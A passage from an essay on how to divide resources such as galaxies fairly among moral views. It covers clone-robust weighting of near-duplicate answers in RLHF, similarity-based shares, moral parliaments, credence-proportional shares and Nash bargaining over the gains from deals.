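Something similar happens when only one group values the other's ideal. Suppose the people who care only about bliss think a galaxy of blissful and wise beings is 90% as good as their own ideal, while those who also insist on wisdom see no value in beings who are blissful but not wise. The equations give the bliss group about 9% of the resources and the other group about 91%, so a rule based on mutual satisfaction favours people who are hard to please.

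However, the method handles continuous parameters well, such as the prioritarians' root. If similarity falls by the same proportion with each equal step along a line, as it did from 0.9 to 0.81, even infinitely many views between two extremes have a finite total weight. In the example, the magnitude would stay at about 1.1 however many moderates registered.

### Near-copies in AI training

Researchers who train AI systems on people's preferences have run into the same problem with near-copies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and an algorithm uses their choices to build a reward function, which scores each answer. Developers then train the model to give answers that score highly.

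*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding a copy of an existing answer can change the scores that the standard algorithm assigns. The algorithm finds the scores that best explain people's choices, with a penalty on large scores. If people compare every pair of answers equally often, it ranks answers by their average win rate, which is essentially the Borda count.

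The proof uses three answers, P, Q and R, and three types of people who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. An answer's score is the sum of its chances of winning against each answer, counting a half for the comparison with itself. P scores 1.59, Q 1.50 and R 1.41. But Q beats R 64% of the time, while P beats R only 45% of the time. Adding an exact copy of R counts those results twice, so Q overtakes P by 2.14 to 2.04. Voting theorists call it crowding when a copy of one candidate changes which of the others wins.

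Developers could remove exact copies in advance, but that would miss answers that differ only by a synonym. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each answer a weight. They represent all possible answers as points in a space, and an answer's weight is the fraction of that space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The algorithm multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers, so comparisons between answers that have many others close to them count less.

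In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners. Two answers have a weight of 37.5% each and the third has 25%. When a new answer appears close to one of the first two, the pair together get 42%, only slightly more than the original answer had alone, and the other answers lose little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in the weighted algorithm's scores can be made as small as desired by putting the new answer close enough to an old one. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data accurately reflect how often each answer would beat every other answer.

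They also tested both algorithms on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of people with different interests. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 in which some descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-copy of food. The standard algorithm gave romance the highest average score with the first set and art the highest with the second. The weighted algorithm's averages were roughly the same both times.

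This was one artificial test with simulated people, and Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. But the test shows that an algorithm can allow for similarity without anyone deciding exactly which answers are duplicates.

### Fairness between near-copies

Weights that work well for scoring answers could still be unfair as shares of resources. In the square, the new answer gets a weight of 39.5% and the original drops from 37.5% to 2.5%. This hardly matters when an algorithm is learning what people like, because people feel much the same about both answers and only their combined weight matters. But if the answers were moral views with a claim to galaxies, the holders of the original view would lose almost all of their share to a near-copy.

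*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) raises this objection and proposes conditions that a better method should meet. Every element should have some weight, with equal weights for elements in symmetrical positions and almost equal weights for elements that are almost identical. A small change in an element's position should change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy of an element should hardly affect the weights of elements far away.

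They considered a stronger condition, under which adding near-copies would leave the total weight of each cluster almost unchanged. An arbiter who wanted to stop splitting would want this condition, but it conflicts with fairness between near-copies. Suppose one view is far from three others that are almost identical. The distant view should get about half the resources, and the other three should share the rest. If those three are equally far from each other, each gets a sixth. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. Both results hold however small the differences are, so one of three practically identical views could get twice as much as another.

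Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the stronger condition and base their weights on overlapping neighbourhoods. For example, the utilitarians could be placed on a scale from 0% to 100% calm. Each point on the scale has one vote, split equally among the groups within a chosen distance of that point, such as ten percentage points. A group's share is its fraction of all the votes cast. The next table compares this with the other methods.

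| Method | X (20% calm) | Y (28% calm) | Z (36% calm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Similarity matrix | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Fraction of the scale closest to each group | 24% | 8% | 68% |
| Overlapping neighbourhoods, ten points each way | 37% | 26% | 37% |

Z does well in the third row only because nobody on the list wants a life that is mostly calm. If the arbiter ended the scale at 50% calm, Z's share would fall from 68% to 36%. Overlapping neighbourhoods avoid this dependence on where the scale ends, and they give the moderates a much larger share than the similarity matrix does. They also guarantee each of n views at least 1/n² of the total, or 1% with ten views.

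This seems the most promising of the three alternatives to equal shares, but the arbiter still has to choose the size of the neighbourhoods. Suppose a fourth group wants 80% calm. If neighbourhoods extend four points each way, none of them overlap and the fourth group gets a quarter of the resources. Its share rises to 36% at ten points and 42% at twenty. Nearly every view counts as separate when neighbourhoods are small, while X, Y and Z count almost as a single family when they are large. The method removes sudden jumps between these results, but it doesn't determine which of them is right. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that averaging over several sizes also meets their conditions, but then the arbiter has to decide how much weight to give each size.

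### Alike in belief, rivals for resources

All these methods need a measure of similarity, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of measure to the user. For moral views, different measures can give opposite results.

In Forethought's example, the worshippers Annie and Bob hold similar beliefs but can't share a galaxy, and Annie would do better to trade with Claudia, an environmentalist. The arbiter could measure how similar people's beliefs are or how easily they can get what they want from the same resources. Annie and Bob would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

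Suppose that in content Annie and Bob are 0.9 similar and neither is at all similar to Claudia. In the use of resources, Annie and Bob are not compatible at all, but each is 0.3 compatible with Claudia, perhaps because temples can stand in forests. The similarity matrix then gives these shares:

| What the arbiter measures | Annie | Bob | Claudia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain count) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
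| Likeness in content | 25.6% | 25.6% | 48.7% |
| Resource-compatibility | 38.9% | 38.9% | 22.2% |

Claudia gets the least when similarity is measured by resource-compatibility and the most under the other measure. If the purpose of the shares is to let people use resources as they think best, resource-compatibility is the better measure, because a galaxy devoted to Bob's deity is no use to Annie. It would also let the preservers and the believers, who both want galaxies left untouched, share one portion without loss. But it gives Claudia less because she can tolerate other people's plans, which seems a poor reason to take resources from her.

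If the shares are meant to represent different ways of understanding what matters, it makes more sense to judge similarity by content. Annie and Bob would then have to divide about half the resources between them, even though neither can use what the other gets.

Compatibility also changes with technology, as it may for people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences. Moral reflection can drive views apart too. Forethought compares this to two people walking from the same place, who will still be close after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If two views are 0.9 similar now and 0.2 similar later, and a third view is unlike both, the fair joint share of the first two rises from 51% to 62.5%. An arbiter who divides the galaxies only once would have to predict the later figure.

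Any practical way of measuring similarity also brings back the problem of how to count views. Procaccia and colleagues suggest comparing texts by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. But a measure based on texts might place religious utilitarians far from secular ones because their doctrines mention God, even though both would use a galaxy in the same way.

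A questionnaire has a similar weakness. Suppose two views agree about how to use galaxies but disagree about God, and a third view disagrees with both on everything. With one question on each topic, the first two views are 0.5 similar, and the similarity matrix gives them 57% of the resources together. If the arbiter asks ten questions about God and one about galaxies, their similarity drops to 0.09 and their joint share rises to 65%. The arbiter would therefore have to decide which questions were near-copies before using the answers to judge how similar the views were. Berriaud and Wattenhofer mention that their method could weight questions about political opinions, but that would require a measure of similarity between questions.

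### Exaggerating differences

When a view's share depends on how unusual it is, its holders have a reason to make it seem more unusual than it is. Y's holders, who get nothing under the similarity matrix, have the most to gain. If they persuaded the arbiter that they thought the other groups' galaxies were only 80% as good as their own, instead of 92%, their share would rise to 37.5%, more than either X or Z would get.

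A family could also exaggerate the differences among its own sects. A family of ten sects that were 0.9 similar to each other got about 35% of the resources on a list with two unrelated views. If the arbiter thought the sects were only 0.5 similar, the family would get 48%. Under the method with overlapping neighbourhoods, a family would do best to place its sects just far enough apart that their neighbourhoods didn't overlap, since each would then count as a full view.

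Some groups could gain weight without lying about their views. Leaders could emphasise whatever set their movement apart and push out members who sympathised with other groups. People who had worked out a compromise between two positions might abandon it, because either extreme would bring them more resources.

The arbiter could test claims about satisfaction by offering choices. For example, it could let Y's holders choose between five galaxies to use in their own way and six that X's holders would use. If Y's holders really thought X's galaxies 80% as good, they would take the five, because six of X's would be worth only 4.8 of their own. At their true figure of 92%, six would be worth about 5.5, so they would lose the value of about half a galaxy by keeping up the pretence. That loss is very small compared with the three eighths of everything they could win. A test would deter exaggeration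 only if the galaxies at stake were worth roughly as much as the share that exaggerating could win.

Every group has some reason to exaggerate its differences from the others, and if one did, the others would have to do the same or lose some of their share. If they all successfully claimed to have nothing in common, every similarity between different entries would be zero and every weight would be one. Each entry would then get the same share, and splitting would benefit a group as much as it did under a plain count.

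## Shares by adherents or credence, and bargaining over the result

Instead of judging how much views differ, the arbiter could divide the resources in proportion to a weight whose total stays the same when views split or merge, such as the number of people who hold each view or one person's credence in it. The theory of bankruptcy shows that only proportional shares remove both the incentive to split and the incentive to merge. Philosophers have worked out schemes of this kind for one person who is unsure which moral view is right, and a large foundation uses a loose version to plan its grants.

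### A parliament of moral theories

In Bostrom's imaginary parliament, delegates bargain before they vote. Suppose someone gives total utilitarianism 10% credence and egoism 90%. They would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on everything else to get this.

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small group has something to offer. The option with the most votes actually always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw. Newberry and Ord use the same deception, since imaginary delegates can't discover it.

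Their main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has four moral views:

- 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most
- 30% that pigs matter too but clams don't, which favours the linguine
- 10% that all animals matter, which favours the curry
- 20% that eating pork is always wrong, which permits the linguine or the curry

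My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it, and delegates who object to the other dishes would bargain hard.

They also argue that the parliament doesn't depend much on how we count theories. Ninety utilitarian delegates vote the same way as nine delegates for each of ten versions of utilitarianism, if all ten versions agree about the choice.

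Splitting can matter if the versions disagree slightly. Suppose 40 of 100 delegates want to leave a galaxy alone and 60 want to settle it. Of those 60, 30 represent X, the utilitarians who want life there to be 20% calm, and 30 represent Y, who want 28%. Each group thinks the other's plan is 92% as good as its own and sees no value in an untouched galaxy. If they expect a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the vote, voting separately is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.576 to each group. Uniting behind 24% calm, which each group thinks is 96% as good as its own plan, is worth the same, 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576. They therefore have no reason to unite, and the galaxy is left alone because that option gets 40 votes and each settlement plan gets only 30, even though most delegates wanted to settle it.

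The problem is the final step, a plurality vote. If there are many galaxies to divide, the arbiter could skip the vote and give each delegate an equal number.

### Theories as owners

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* makes a similar proposal for one person's money. Each theory owns a share in proportion to the person's credence in it. In Lloyd's example, a banker plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations, so she should divide her donations 60–40.

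Maximising expected choiceworthiness would usually send all the money to one cause. Suppose each theory implies that its favoured cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other. The expected value of a dollar is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for health and 2.6 for future generations, so health would get everything, even though the banker is 40% confident that this is a mistake.

Lloyd considers whether the attraction of a 60–40 split is only a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds put only a fifth into bonds. Lloyd agrees that this looks irrational, but finds the intuition about the banker much more robust on reflection. Lloyd also argues that uncertainty about morality differs from uncertainty about facts.

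The comparison with investors counts more against equal shares than against Lloyd's theory. The investors' mistake is to divide their money according to the number of funds, and the equal-share rule makes the same mistake with the number of views. Under Lloyd's theory, if the banker divided her health theory into two versions, their combined share would still be 60%.

This assumes that she keeps her total credence fixed when she divides the theory, but the experiments on partition dependence suggest that many people would not. An arbiter collecting people's credences could ask about broad theories first and then about their versions, but would have to decide which theories count as broad.

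Kaczmarek, Lloyd and colleagues develop the same idea under the name *Moral Marketplace Theory*. They imagine a representative for each theory, who can spend that theory's share alone or sign contracts with the others. If no contract would benefit everyone who signs it, the money stays divided by credence.

In one of their cases, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and *anti-natalism*, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. The utilitarian representative wants to pay for fertility treatment, and the anti-natalist wants to pay for contraception. If each spends half of Jane's savings, the two donations cancel out. Both representatives see some value in bed nets that protect children from malaria, so they agree to spend everything on those.

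### A foundation with several worldviews

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy already uses a version of this approach to allocate money. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why it supports several *worldviews*, which combine moral values with debatable beliefs about facts and methods. For example, people who think chickens matter even a little may consider farm animal welfare a far better cause than global health, while people who think chickens don't matter see no value in farm animal welfare. Karnofsky stresses that supporting several worldviews does not mean dividing the money evenly between them.

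Karnofsky argues for spreading money across worldviews partly because returns diminish. He guesses that in some causes, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly then does 14 units of good, while putting it all behind the best worldview does 10. This is a good reason, but it is weaker for views on which each extra galaxy does as much good as the last.

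He also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest should spend some of it on the others' most important causes. The rich person could give up as much as half of what they would have achieved, but everyone else would benefit enormously. The agreement protects small worldviews without giving them equal budgets, since the rich person has to fund the others' causes only up to the point where returns diminish.

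In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered dividing money equally between a worldview that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. It called this "blunt and unprincipled" but useful as a starting point. It preferred to consider how credible each worldview was, how much would be at stake if it were correct, and what bargains the worldviews' representatives might have made in advance.

The foundation also had to decide how many worldviews there were. A person could focus on the near or the distant future, and could count animals or not, which makes four combinations. But the two that focus on the distant future led to almost the same grants, so the foundation expected to treat them as one. Under equal shares, merging them would have cut the money for the distant future from a half to a third. The foundation instead expected to recommend more than half for it, because it was judging the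 strength of the case, not the number of worldviews that supported it.

The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has changed its list of worldviews. *Worldview Diversification* describes four, which emphasise global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It says the organisation generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and has no precise formula. A funder can work this way because it is deciding about its own grants and can revise them next year. An arbiter who divided the galaxies by personal credences would impose those credences on eight billion people who had never agreed to them.

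### People's claims and small views

For a division among many people, the number of holders is a more natural weight, because only a view's holders, not the view itself, can suffer from having too few galaxies. In the first example with three views, equal shares gave C's holders twelve times as much per person as A's holders. The arbiter could justify this to A's holders only by saying that too many other people agreed with them.

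A headcount could reflect people's doubts by giving each person one unit of support to divide among several views. Someone evenly torn between A and C would give half a unit to each. If A then split into two views, its supporters would have no more support to give than before.

Proportional shares give small groups some protection, so the usual reply that headcounts let large groups crowd out small ones is only partly true of them. In an ordinary vote, A's holders could use their 75% majority to take everything. Division by headcount leaves a quarter of the resources to the others, and nobody can outvote them on how to use it. Newberry and Ord recommend their lottery for a similar reason, since it gives even a small minority some influence.

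But a group that makes up a millionth of the population still gets only a millionth of the total. To protect such a group, the arbiter could guarantee every view a minimum, but the arbiter would then be back to having to count views. For example, if each view were guaranteed 0.1%, a group that registered as a hundred views would get 10%.

Forethought's essay on moral diversity uses the number of powerholders as a proxy for the number of value systems. It estimates that 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best, assuming they differ from each other about as much as two randomly chosen people do. In one example, one person in 10,000 would devote most of their resources to the correct values. The chance of including at least one such person would then be about 10% with 1,000 randomly chosen powerholders and about 63% with 10,000.

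Forethought warns that real powerholders would probably be much more alike than this, especially if a close-knit group, such as employees of an AI company, seized power. If 10,000 powerholders had only 100 independently formed sets of values between them, the chance that any of them had the correct values would fall from 63% to about 1%. A headcount can therefore be a fair basis for dividing resources among people even when it is a very poor measure of how many views they represent.

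### When people can make copies of themselves

Counting holders protects against splitting only if nobody can manufacture holders. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss minds that run on computers and could be produced in huge numbers, which might give them very strong claims to resources and influence. If each digital mind counted as a holder, a single mind could outnumber humanity after doubling 33 times. Its view would then have about 8.6 billion holders and get more than half of the resources.

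The arbiter could count all the copies as one person. This is reasonable on the day they are made, but after a century apart they might have different friends, memories and moral views. The arbiter would then have to decide when two copies had become two people, which is the same kind of problem as deciding when two sects have become two views.

Alternatively, the arbiter could give one unit of weight to everyone alive on a certain date, and have any later copies of a person split that person's unit. Copying would then add no weight. But the billionth copy of someone would have a billionth of a normal share through no fault of their own. The arbiter would also need a policy on children, because a community with large families also gains weight by adding people, only more slowly than by copying.

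Choosing a date would give anyone who could make copies a reason to make them before it. A company might also build new minds that are not copies of anyone and train them to accept its owners' view. The arbiter could make those minds share the owners' units, but only by treating them as the owners' property or dependants, which would be unfair if they were people in their own right.

### Between equal shares and headcount

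A rule could give small views extra weight without making all views equal. For example, it could give a view with *h* holders a weight of h^a, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Shares are proportional to headcount if *a* is 1 and equal if *a* is 0. If *a* is 1/2, the weight is the square root of the number of holders, so a view with a hundred times as many holders as another gets ten times as much.

When a view splits into m equal parts, each part has h/m holders. Their combined weight is

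m × (h/m)^a = m^(1−a) × h^a

Splitting therefore multiplies the view's weight by m^(1−a). Under the square-root rule, splitting into four parts doubles the weight, and splitting into a hundred multiplies it by ten. When shares are proportional to headcount, the multiplier is always 1.

Another rule divides some of the resources equally and the rest by headcount. The table shows what happens under each rule when A splits into four equal views.

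| Rule | A's total, before and after | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% → 66.7% | 33.3% → 16.7% | 33.3% → 16.7% |
| Square root of holders | 55.9% → 71.7% | 28.0% → 17.9% | 16.1% → 10.4% |
| One fifth equally, the rest by headcount | 66.7% → 73.3% | 21.7% → 18.3% | 11.7% → 8.3% |
| Headcount | 75% → 75% | 18.75% → 18.75% | 6.25% → 6.25% |

Under the mixed rule, only a fifth of the resources depends on the count, so A's holders can gain at most about 13 percentage points, however many entries they register. Under the square-root rule, they could get 90% of the resources by splitting into 51 parts.

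If the other views split too, the square-root rule ends up giving each family a share proportional to its headcount. Every family gains by splitting further, so each would continue until every entry had a single holder and a weight of 1. The arbiter could reach the same division by counting people, without processing eight billion entries.

Moving *a* closer to 1 weakens the incentive to split, but it also weakens the protection for small views. Suppose a view with 8,000 holders joins the list. The square-root rule gives it about 650 times its share by headcount. If *a* is 0.9, splitting into ten parts raises a view's weight by only 26%, but the small view gets less than four times its share by headcount. Values of *a* above 1 reward merging. If *a* were 2, B and C would together have 6.5% as separate views and 10% if they merged.

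### Dividing the gains from a deal

All these rules determine what people start with. Once they trade, the outcome also depends on how they divide the gains, and under one standard method, that division depends on the number of bargainers.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which Tomasik applied to ecologists and animal welfarists, selects the deal with the largest product of gains, so a deal that gains two sides 4 units each beats one that gains them 2 and 6. John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only solution with four properties:

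- Changing the scale on which a bargainer measures utility makes no difference.
- No other available deal is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing a deal that they would not have chosen makes no difference.

The scale property is useful when people disagree about morality, because multiplying all of a view's scores by ten does not give it an advantage. But the requirement of equal treatment applies to bargainers, so the result depends on who counts as a bargainer.

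Suppose two views can gain one unit between them and divide it however they like. If one gets x, the other gets 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is 1/2, so they divide the gain equally.

Now suppose the first view has two representatives who want exactly the same thing. Anything that view gains benefits both of them, so each counts a gain of x, and the product becomes

x × x × (1 − x) = x² − x³

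Its slope is 2x − 3x², which is zero when x is 2/3. The view's share of the gain has risen from a half to two thirds, although its aims and resources haven't changed. With m identical representatives it gets m/(m + 1), the same share the equal-share rule would give it for registering m entries against one rival.

This affects Moral Marketplace Theory, because Kaczmarek and colleagues give theories resources in proportion to credence but divide the gains with the unweighted Nash solution. The initial shares limit how much a theory can gain by splitting. Suppose two equally credible theories would each get 50 units alone, or 120 together to divide freely. The Nash solution would give each of them 60. If one of them had two representatives, it would get about 63 and the other about 57. Under equal shares, by contrast, a second entry would raise its share of all the resources from a half to two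 thirds.

But sometimes nearly everything depends on the deal, as it does for Jane. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' figures, spending all her savings on fertility treatment is worth 10 to the utilitarian and −10 to the anti-natalist. Spending them on contraception is worth the reverse, and spending them on bed nets is worth 3 to both. Suppose Jane thinks of ten versions of utilitarianism that agree on these values, and gives each one a representative. The product is now largest if 17% of her savings goes to fertility treatment and 83% to bed nets. The anti-natalist's gain falls from 3 to about 0.8, even though Jane is no less confident in anti-natalism than before.

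### Why uniting can weaken a group

Merging has the opposite effect, which economists call the *joint-bargaining paradox* or the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi. Suppose three people must agree how to divide a dollar. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them bargain as one person, they get only half, so together they lose a sixth of a dollar by cooperating. The four churches that settled their differences lost part of their joint share in the same way.

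Chae and Heidhues extend the Nash solution to coalitions by combining the members' preferences into a single player's. Forming a coalition then doesn't benefit its members in *pure bargaining*, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. They show that it can benefit them in other situations. For example, suppose the utilitarians want to buy one galaxy, and either Annie's congregation or Bob's could sell them one. The utilitarians can play the two sellers against each other to get a low price. If the congregations negotiated together, they could ask for more, even though they worship different deities.

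The loss from merging also depends on what people give up when they join. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, models a negotiation in which members of a coalition keep the same chances to make proposals as everyone else, so they don't lose influence by joining. The paradox disappears in an example where earlier models had produced it.

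### Weighting the bargainers

Weights can also remove the gain from splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it before multiplying. With two equally credible theories, the product is x^(1/2) × (1 − x)^(1/2), which is still largest when x is 1/2. If one theory becomes two identical theories with a credence of 1/4 each, its part of the product is

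x^(1/4) × x^(1/4) = x^(1/2)

This is the same as before the split, so Jane would still give everything to bed nets. For a negotiation among many people, each group's exponent could be its fraction of all holders. The coalition dividing the dollar would then have an exponent of 2/3 and get two thirds of the money, the same total its members got when they bargained separately.

Kaczmarek and colleagues say in a note that the difference between the weighted and unweighted solutions is unimportant for their purposes. That is fair for the cases they discuss, where each theory has one representative, but the difference matters if someone can divide a theory. The solutions also give different results when theories have unequal credence. If one theory has 90% credence and the other 10%, and they can freely divide a gain of 20 units, the unweighted solution gives them 10 each and the weighted one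 gives them 18 and 2. A defender of the market comparison might prefer the equal division, since a rich trader doesn't automatically get most of the profit from a deal with a poor one. But each trader's equal share depends on how many traders there are, so the defender also needs a way to count them.

### One deal or many

Once the theories are weighted, there is still the question of how many decisions they should bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours donating to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes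 the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to let two people die and donate to help prevent extinction, which follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory. On a scale from −10 to 10, this combination scores 9 under both theories, while the two coin tosses have an expected score of 0 under both.

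Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, because combining every decision in a lifetime is impractical and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together all the plans they can decide on now, so Jenny should make both of her choices at once, since she can easily do so.

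The same advice would favour negotiating over all the galaxies at once. If two equally weighted groups bargained over one galaxy at a time, they might halve each one or toss a coin for it. People who wanted only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way could then lose half of that galaxy to utilitarians and receive billions of half-galaxies they had no use for. In a single negotiation, they could keep the whole Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the rest.
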